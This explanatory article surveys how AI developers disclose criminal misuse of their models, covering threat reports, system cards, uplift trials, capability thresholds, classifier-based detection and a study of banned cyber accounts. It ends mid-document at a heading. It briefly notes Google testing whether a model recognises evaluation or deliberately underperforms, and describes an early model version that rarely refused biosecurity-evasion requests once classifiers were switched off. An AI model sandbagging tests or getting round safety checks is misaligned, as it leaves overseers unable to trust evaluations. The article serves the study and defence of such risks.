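# How AI developers disclose that their models could be, or have been, misused for serious crimes

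## What companies disclose about criminal misuse, and to whom

Before releasing a large AI model, the company that developed it may warn outsiders that it could help someone commit fraud, break into computers or make a weapon. Once the model is in use, the company may report that people have tried to use it for such crimes. Most of these models are language models, programs that produce text and computer code on request. Misuse here means a person's use of a model to cause harm or commit a crime, and excludes harm that a model causes without anyone directing it.

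Outsiders depend on these disclosures because conversations with a model are private. A bank can see a fraudulent transfer and the police can see the victim's complaint, but usually only the company that runs the model can see that the fraudster used it to draft the messages. That company also largely decides what to disclose and to whom.

### Feasible misuse and observed misuse

A warning about feasible misuse concerns harm that tests suggest a model could assist, whether or not anyone has tried. An early example is OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the language model GPT-2. The company warned that malicious users might use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate people online, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI had no criminal case to cite, but in a small demonstration,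 staff trained the model further on Amazon reviews and used it to write new ones with a chosen star rating and product category.

Observed misuse is harmful use, attempted or successful, that a company found on its own service. In July 2026 OpenAI described a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Cambodia. Its operators invented dating profiles and investment experts, translated messages to their targets, and forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) estimates from the scammers' own messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The company could not establish how much money the targets lost.

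Companies base warnings about feasible misuse on tests and a forecast of how people will behave, and the forecast may be wrong. Their reports of observed misuse draw on records of real conversations, but cover only the misuse they caught.

A model may have a dangerous ability that no criminal has yet used, and a person with criminal aims may get nothing useful from a model. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The request counts as observed misuse even though it failed.

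In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that these people were working scientists and that the company did not claim they meant harm. The company added that older models such as Claude Opus 4 fell well short of being able to meaningfully assist such work. A developer can therefore disclose a case as misuse even when the user's intent is unknown and the model probably contributed little.

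### Audiences and documents

Companies send different documents to different readers, and a single case may produce several of them.

| Audience | Usual document | What it contains | Kind of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | System card | A model's test results, risks and safeguards, published with the model | Mainly feasible |
| The public | Threat report | Case studies of misuse that the company detected and stopped | Observed |
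| The public | Transparency statistics | Periodic counts, for instance of banned accounts | Observed |
| Police | Referral | Information about a particular user, which the company volunteers | Observed |
| Regulators | Incident filing | An account of a serious event, in some places a legal duty | Mainly observed |
| Other companies | Private intelligence | Account details and indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders recognise an attack | Observed |
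| Victims | No standard document | At most a direct notice | Observed |

The Cambodian case shows how several of these channels work together. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, where some of the scammers' conversations took place. It banned the accounts, then passed further signals to industry partners and "relevant authorities", and published its findings. WhatsApp could see the messages arriving, while OpenAI could see how the operators composed them, along with internal notes on staff debts and fines that pointed to forced labour. Each company saw only part of the operation, which is the practical reason for companies to share information privately.

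Anthropic describes a similar sequence on its investigations team's page, *Threat Intelligence*. Investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what the user was doing, attribute it to someone "where the evidence allows", ban the accounts and use the findings to improve safeguards. Last, the company shares what it has learned with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public, but only "when relevant".

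Victims are missing from that list. They have the most immediate use for a warning, but how to warn them is the least settled. OpenAI also did not mention them among the steps it said it took in the Cambodian case, although its investigators had read conversations that referred to individuals losing thousands of dollars. Warning victims can be difficult because a scammer's chat log may contain only a first name, and the messaging platform or the police are often better placed to find the person.

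### How the practice developed

GPT-2 was the first prominent case of a developer holding back a language model out of concern about misuse. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), but released only a much smaller version. The company called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to allow time for discussion before many organisations had similar systems.

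In May 2019 OpenAI turned the decision into a procedure called staged release, in which it would publish successively larger versions of the model and assess the effects after each. MIT Technology Review reported that the first version was about 8 per cent of the full model's size and the next about a quarter. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model's implications. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. These disclosures all concerned feasible misuse. Companies began regularly reporting observed misuse later, once they ran models as online services with accounts they could investigate.

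On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published their first joint findings on state-linked users. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) profiled one Russian, one North Korean, one Iranian and two Chinese groups. Microsoft already tracked these groups through their hacking infrastructure and shared what it knew with OpenAI, which looked for them on its own platform. The companies then disabled the accounts. The Russian group had researched satellite and radar technology, and one of the Chinese groups had used the models much like a search engine. The companies saw no particularly novel attack techniques, but they published the findings to expose what they called "early-stage, incremental moves". Because the search started from groups Microsoft already knew, it could reveal little about criminals whom nobody was tracking.

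Microsoft also set out principles that still describe the practice fairly well. It said it would act against malicious users of its own AI services, promptly notify other providers when it found threat actors using their AI, exchange information with others in the field, and inform the public "as appropriate".

A few months later, OpenAI reported on covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. One operator was Stoic, an Israeli firm. Meta banned the firm from its platforms and sent it a cease and desist letter, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*.

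Publication became routine in 2025. Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had been the first AI research lab to publish reports of this kind. The company issued further collections in June, with ten case studies (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025), and in October. In announcing the October edition (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025), it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Google published a first analysis in January 2025, and Anthropic published a report on misuse of Claude dated March 2025. The companies had also begun to use one another's work, as when a published Anthropic report helped OpenAI link two cases.

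OpenAI changed its format during 2026. In February it still published a collection, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which listed eight entries under case studies, from romance scams to Chinese influence work. After that came a run of narrower reports:

- 10 June: two clusters of accounts, likely from China, that posted about American data centres and tariffs, in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).
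- 31 July: the Cambodian scam network.
- 25 August: a Russian campaign built around a supposed think tank, in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).
- 30 September: an attempt to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which could help someone copy its abilities, in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.
- 8 October: one Russian and one Iranian influence operation, in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

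OpenAI has also given older case studies their own pages. *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), for example, covers a job scam first described in the June 2025 collection.

The narrower format leaves room for evidence. In the August report, for example, OpenAI's investigators said they had checked 36 articles on the think tank's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. But anyone who wants to know how many operations OpenAI stopped in a given period, or whether scams are growing relative to propaganda, now has to compile the count from separate pages. Neither format shows how many cases the company investigated and chose not to publish.

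### Who publishes today

Four large developers regularly publish accounts of AI misuse: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic still groups many cases into a single report, a format OpenAI has moved away from. Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 across seven areas of harm.

Google's series comes from its Threat Intelligence Group, which published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) in November 2025 and further issues in February, May and September 2026. The latest issue, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is dated 16 November 2026 and covers misuse of Gemini models and other developers' tools. Google also sells security products, and it promoted one in the accompanying announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

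Microsoft publishes more often but on a less regular schedule. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), released in March, is a general study, and its *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), released in October, covers North Korean hackers. Microsoft's yearly *Digital Defense Report* (2026) also has a chapter on AI. Like Google, Microsoft is a security company as well as an AI provider, and much of what it reports concerns how attackers use AI, regardless of who made the model.

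For years, Meta has published reports on covert networks that it removed from Facebook and Instagram, including some networks that used AI-generated material. These reports cover accounts on its social networks, not what people do with Llama, its family of downloadable models.

The remaining developers have published much less. Through 2025, xAI (which makes Grok), the French company Mistral, and the main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, had no well-known series of threat reports. It is uncertain whether any of them has started one since. The lack of reports is weak evidence that criminals avoid their models. OpenAI's investigators found in 2025 that threat actors moved between several models, including DeepSeek's, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise reported that an operator may use different models at different stages of the same job.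 Some misuse of a developer's models therefore becomes public through a competitor's reports, even if the developer publishes none.

### Why developers of open-weight models often cannot see misuse

Some of these companies could publish more than they do. xAI, for example, runs Grok as an online service and can examine what its users ask. Others are limited in what they can report because they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used.

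When a person uses a model such as ChatGPT or Claude, the model runs on computers that the company operates or rents. The company can keep a record of the messages and answers, run classifiers over it (automated systems that label messages or accounts as likely harmful or harmless), link it to an account and a payment method, and close the account. With an open-weight model, the developer releases the model's files, and users run the model on their own machines or ones they rent. The developer receives nothing back, so it has no logs to search and no accounts to ban, and it cannot recall the copies. Anyone who has the files can also alter the model, including its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

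Many developers of open-weight models also offer them through their own apps, where they can still monitor use as any other provider can. A cloud company that hosts a model for its customers may be able to detect abuse there, though the developer cannot.

OpenAI faced this problem in May 2019, when only the smallest version of GPT-2 was public. Before releasing the next version, it considered factors including evidence of use "in the wild" and "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses". For a developer in that position, the warning before release matters most, because there may be no observed misuse to report afterwards and no way to correct a mistake.

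Investigators can sometimes uncover misuse by starting with the victim. Google based its May 2026 findings partly on work by Mandiant, its subsidiary that helps organisations after a break-in. Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 1 December 2026) describes how attackers used AI to speed up intrusions into servers. This approach does not require the model developer's cooperation. It works much better for hacking, which leaves traces on the victim's machines, than for fraud or the planning of violence, where a message written with a local model may look like any other.

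Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case from Mali in which a single subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic assessed the subscriber to be a consultant working with the country's intelligence service. As The Next Web reported, Anthropic detected the engineering work and banned the account. The ban did not affect the finished platform, which ran on local models on its operators' premises.

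## Testing whether a model could help with a serious crime before release

When a developer warns that its model could be misused for a serious crime, it is usually predicting a crime that, as far as it knows, nobody has committed with the model. Because it cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, it breaks the crime into parts, tests the parts it can test safely, and relies on judgment for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of industry practice, describes the goal as determining whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as by making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

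### From a threat model to a system card

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might commit the crime, how they would do it and what harm would follow. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, starts from a type of actor, a scenario and a severe harm. According to *Risky Business*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI considered two kinds of actor for ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that could carry out tasks on a computer. A novice might learn from the model how to make or use dangerous biological materials, and an expert might use it to create or modify a known threat more easily. OpenAI also expected that a successful attempt would take weeks or months of repeated questions, giving the company time to notice.

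Which tests a company runs depends on whether it is considering misuse by novices or by experts. Novices need explanations and help with mistakes, and a company can measure how well a model provides these by recruiting people without specialist training to use it. Experts need help at the edge of their field, and only other experts can grade that help.

The company then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it says it will add safeguards or restrict release. If it sets the threshold before it sees the results, it has less room to explain away an awkward score.

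Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests of the model's own knowledge and skill. They include knowledge questions about biological weapons, long virology tasks, computational biology, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Testers often use a version of the model without safety training, because a refusal would hide what the model knows. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several of these "helpful-only" versions, taken from different points in training, alongside ordinary ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the versions had different strengths, so the company compiled the highest scores any of them achieved.

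Cyber tests are more direct than tests for biological weapons. Testers can give a model real software in a closed environment and check whether its attack works. No equivalent test exists for a biological weapon, so developers also run uplift trials, in which people attempt part of the task with and without the model.

Safeguard tests then measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, and whether classifiers catch those it doesn't refuse. Anthropic's much-quoted remark about Claude Opus 4.6 and "heinous crimes" was about whether the model would help, and did not come from an uplift trial. Safeguard results can change quickly, because a developer can retrain a model to refuse far more easily than it can remove the model's knowledge.

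Finally, the company decides whether to release the model and with which protections. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's specialist teams wrote up their findings, an internal group called Alignment Stress Testing criticised the write-up, and the company consulted outside experts. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, and the chief executive then made the decision. Both work for the company that sells the model. Outsiders can use the system card to check their reasoning, but usually only once the model is on sale.

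### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. Suppose people without the model score *C* on average and people with it score *T*. A company can report the ratio, *T* / *C*, or the difference, *T* − *C*. These invented results show how far the two can diverge:

| Task | Score without the model | Score with the model | Ratio | Difference |
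|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |
| Moderate | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30 points |
| Easier | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 40 points |

If the scores are the share of people who succeed, the model makes success on the hard task five times as likely but adds only 8 successes per 100 attempts. On the easier task it adds 40, although the ratio is much lower. The ratio helps estimate how much a model multiplies an existing risk, while the difference shows how many more of the people who try would succeed. A reader given only one of these figures needs the score without the model to work out the other.

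The score without the model also limits how high the ratio can go. If people score 50 per cent without the model, even a perfect score with it gives a ratio of only 2. When the score without the model is close to zero, one or two lucky participants can change the ratio greatly.

A model's measured uplift, the help it gives beyond other available tools, depends on which tools the control group has. It will be larger if the group has a search engine than if it has last year's chatbot. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets its thresholds, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021. Otherwise each new model might show little uplift over the previous one, while the total help available to criminals kept growing.

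A plan's score is also different from its chance of success. If a crime has five necessary steps and a person has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. A model that raises the chance at each step to 60 per cent raises the overall chance to almost 8 per cent. The uplift is a factor of 1.2 at each step but about 2.5 for the whole crime. But if the person is certain to fail at one step even with the model, help with the other four does not raise the chance of success.

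### The Claude Opus 4 trial of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. In Anthropic's biological uplift trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet access. Two other groups could also use a version of one of the new models without safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people, and graders marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

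| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 38 points |

Anthropic had already estimated thresholds for this ratio, using a simple model of how many people might try to acquire such a weapon and how likely they were to succeed. It judged that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, below the lower threshold.

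The error margins make that result much less reassuring. The ratio would be 6.3 if the true averages were 12 per cent for the control group and 76 per cent for the Opus group, but 1.3 if they were 38 and 50. Both averages are unlikely to be wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, but the trial did not clearly show whether the ratio was one that Anthropic considered acceptable.

The difference is more reliable, at 38 points, plus or minus about 18 if the two errors are independent. Claude Opus 4 probably helped people write better plans, but the trial could not show precisely how much.

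Another weakness of the scale was that no model could have reached the level of 5 in this trial. The control group averaged 25 per cent, so even a perfect score would have produced a ratio of 4.

### Why Anthropic added safeguards without proof

Based on this trial and its other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. It therefore released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), whose protections included tighter security against theft of the model's files and classifiers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the previous level.

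Anthropic said it was taking a "precautionary and provisional action" with Claude Opus 4 because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", according to Ho and Berg in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It did not announce that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities, later gave the same explanation, saying that as scores improved, the company could no longer be confident that its best model would not give this kind of uplift.

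The case for acting on this basis is that leaving out needed safeguards could do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. A company that waited for proof might not get it until after an attack. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *H* the expected harm from releasing it without stronger safeguards if it is, and *S* the burden of adding them. If the safeguards would prevent most of the harm, they are worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *S*. When the possible harm is an epidemic, even a small *p* may be enough.

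*S* is not zero, however, because biology safeguards also block students, doctors and researchers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. A company can correct excessive caution in this way, but it cannot take back dangerous help once someone has used it.

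MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that Anthropic now treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. The company therefore focuses its tests on a higher threshold, which concerns help for experts.

### How the companies' thresholds compare

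Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for biological weapons, but they word them differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the levels | CB-1 and CB-2 | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Help for less skilled people | CB-1: significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Critical: uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
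| Help for experts | CB-2: replacing the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon | Critical: enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the whole job without people | No separate level in the 2025 framework |
| Cyber attacks | No formal threshold in the 2025 policy | Critical: attacking many well-protected systems without human help | Critical: uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

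Companies can use the same word to mean different things. Google DeepMind's "Critical" level for biological misuse concerns people with limited resources, which makes it closer to OpenAI's "High" than to OpenAI's "Critical". If one company rates its model Critical and another rates its model High, the labels alone don't show which model is more dangerous.

Google DeepMind's threshold is also harder to assess because it depends on expected harm, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's mostly describe what the model enables someone to do. Google DeepMind therefore has to estimate how many people would attempt the crime, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Those estimates bring the assessment closer to what the public cares about, but none of them comes from testing the model.

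OpenAI has published the most specific threshold for cyber misuse. In *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

The policies are also changing. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the company's new Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model's capabilities become critical. Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026 that puts less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of a Claude system card. This approach may suit the evidence better,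 but it also makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its policy.

None of the three companies has a separate threshold for fraud, even though threat reports regularly cover scams. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest, with a level for "harmful manipulation". The companies reserve thresholds for harm on a very large scale, so a tool that makes ordinary scams cheaper may never reach one.

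### What the latest system cards report

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for approved organisations.

Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Part of its evidence came from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

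- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4.
- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 said so.
- No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

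If the teams used all 16 hours, or about two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made them roughly seven times faster. But the graders did not find the resulting plans very feasible. The time saving also relies on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the model, which is weaker evidence than the performance of a control group.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2. He objected that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have put it above, and he doubted that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The first objection matters most for the public because, without a stated cut-off, readers can see that scores are rising but cannot tell how close they are to the point where Anthropic would act.

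Anthropic reported that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the 5.1 card, including one that used the Firefox browser. The 5.2 card covers cyber in a separate chapter from biological and autonomy thresholds.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical misuse, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

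The cyber rating dates from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold, meaning that, given suitable tools, it can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and attack them without human direction. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded with measures including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and more monitoring. With this rating, unlike the biological ones, OpenAI states directly that the model has the ability.

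For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate sets of tests for the High and Critical levels, as well as exploratory tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which the model had to predict whether experiments would support particular hypotheses. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. In another test, Sequitur Research asked the model to carry out a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms. Both tests measure skill at ordinary science. They can show that a model is becoming a better research assistant, but someone still has to judge how much that would help a weapons maker.

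Outside testers have provided some of the most informative evidence. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and found no distinct step change in biological ability. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes a weakness in the safeguards. Versions with the full set of safeguards consistently refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, but an early version rarely refused them when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

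Pre-release testing worked as intended here, because the testers found a fault and the developer corrected it before the public could use the model. But the schedule was tight. SecureBio delivered its first findings after four days and its final report on 13 November, four days before release. A perfect score on a test the developer has just learned about is also weaker evidence than one on a new test.

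**Gemini 4 Argon.** Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) compares the model with Google's Critical levels for CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, and for CBRN also with the new Tracked level. Independent testers took part in all three areas. For CBRN, Google also checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed, since either could make a dangerous model look safe.

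Google tested the safeguards separately. One group of tests checked whether the safeguards cover the kinds of harmful request they should catch, and another checked how well they withstand attempts to defeat them. Distinguishing the two is useful because a classifier can be very hard to fool about one danger while missing another completely.

### What the tests cannot settle

The trials are small. If ten novices try a dangerous task with a model's help and all ten fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a company would need about 300 participants, all of whom fail. Few organisations could recruit, supervise and grade that many people for a task lasting several days. Pooling several small trials is also difficult, because researchers define "non-expert" differently and use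 different control groups and scoring rules.

Many of the cheaper tests can no longer rule out danger because models now score too well on them. Developers reasoned that a model that could not answer basic questions about virology could hardly guide someone through a weapons project. But a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since a model that answers every question may still be of little use in a laboratory. Anthropic wrote in its Claude Opus 4.6 card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model was approaching or exceeding high scores on such tests. Replacements take time to build, while new versions of models appear every few weeks. By MCNAIR's count, the newest automated test for CB-2 in the assessment of Mythos 5.1 dated from May 2026, three models and several months earlier.

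Companies also have to use proxies for crimes that nobody can ethically test. They replace dangerous organisms with harmless ones, laboratory work with simulations, and a finished weapon with a written plan. These tests may overstate the danger, because writing a plan doesn't take the manual skill and luck that laboratory work requires. They may also understate it, because a determined criminal could keep asking the model for months, while a trial might last two days. Once a model is in use, companies can try to estimate uplift from real cases, but that is too late to prevent the first ones.

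Weaknesses in a company's tests affect how to read its conclusion. The company may report evidence that its model could help with a serious crime, or only that it could not rule this out. It can reach the second conclusion because the model has improved, or because the test was too small or too easy. Both conclusions may justify the same safeguards, but only the first gives the public evidence that the danger is real.

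When its earlier models were still rated High for cyber capability, OpenAI wrote in a notice that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had stated that the model met the Critical threshold.

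## Finding misuse on a running service and measuring it

Once a model is in use, its developer has records of what people asked for, but misuse makes up a tiny part of them and often looks like ordinary work. The developer has to find the suspicious conversations, work out who was behind them and judge how much harm they did. An error at any of these stages affects the figures it publishes.

### From messages to a case

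Anthropic says the leads for its investigations come from its own detection tools and enforcement team, and from outside intelligence partners and publicly available material.

Companies use classifiers to sort messages first because people cannot read them all. When crime is rare, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. If users send a billion messages and 10,000 of them are part of a crime, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand would produce 9,000 correct flags and about a million false ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, so a single flag is little more than a reason for the company to look further.

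Reviewers can then read the surrounding conversation. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text, modify code or create a website could be innocent or abusive depending on its context. For example, translating forty similar love letters to different people suggests a romance scam, while translating one does not. For this reason OpenAI looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Reviewers can still misread a pattern, because a security consultant testing a client's network asks many of the same questions as an intruder would.

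A tip from another company can supply context that a chat log lacks, as WhatsApp's did in the Cambodian scam case. But such tips usually concern people someone was already watching, as Microsoft's leads did in 2024.

Investigators next look for other accounts in the same operation. In August 2026 OpenAI started with some AI-generated social media posts and traced them to the rest of the Russian think-tank campaign. One operator had also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at countries including Germany, France and the United States, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Links like these help show how large an operation is, but investigators may mistake unrelated people who use the same tools for one group, or miss a link and count one group as several.

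Attribution is usually less certain than the misuse itself. In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian influence operation in Latin America whose operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The evidence suggested connections to an organisation called Politology, or La Compania, which reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific threat actor (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

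The wording of an attribution shows how strong the evidence is. In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic called its attribution of one espionage operation "consistent with" public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. That phrase leaves open the possibility that someone else was responsible. Anthropic also warned that investigators can no longer infer much from an attacker's sophistication, because AI lets individuals run operations that used to require a skilled team.

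The company then bans the accounts, but the people behind the misuse can still open new accounts or switch to another model. The account holder may also not be the criminal. In one case from Anthropic's September report, an attacker spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim.

Finally, the company adjusts its classifiers and other safeguards to catch similar behaviour. Those changes also affect which cases it finds next, so trends in its data are hard to interpret.

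### A year of accounts banned for cyber misuse

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic employees Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose those with enough detail to classify what the user was doing, so the 832 are a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned.

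To compare the accounts, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are broad aims such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the behaviours from the summary and matched them to catalogue entries. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

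| Purpose for which the user turned to the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

The shares overlap because most accounts used many techniques. Of the accounts, 560 (67.3 per cent) sought help with offensive tooling, which an attacker typically builds before an intrusion. Only 54 used the model for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. These figures cover what people used the model for, whether or not an attack followed.

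The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them, because multiplying would make the whole score zero if any part was zero. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would then appear harmless. The drawback is that the score indicates how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

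Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques was also a poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. It also made little difference whether people used a chat window, a direct software connection or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

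The clearest difference was the stage of the attack at which people used the model. High-risk users were more likely to have the model work inside a network they had already broken into, while the rest mostly used it to prepare. Accounts involved in lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

One espionage operation from November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Its operators had built scaffolding, software around the model that let it carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction. MITRE ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of autonomous operation, so counting techniques would not have captured the autonomy that made the case unusual. Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to become the main sign of a dangerous user as work inside networks becomes more common.

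The scoring method probably explains part of the pattern. The score includes the model's contribution and the potential impact, so someone who uses the model during a live intrusion will tend to score highly. The study is therefore better evidence about which accounts Anthropic should investigate first than about which ones caused the most damage.

### Why banned accounts cannot show how common misuse is

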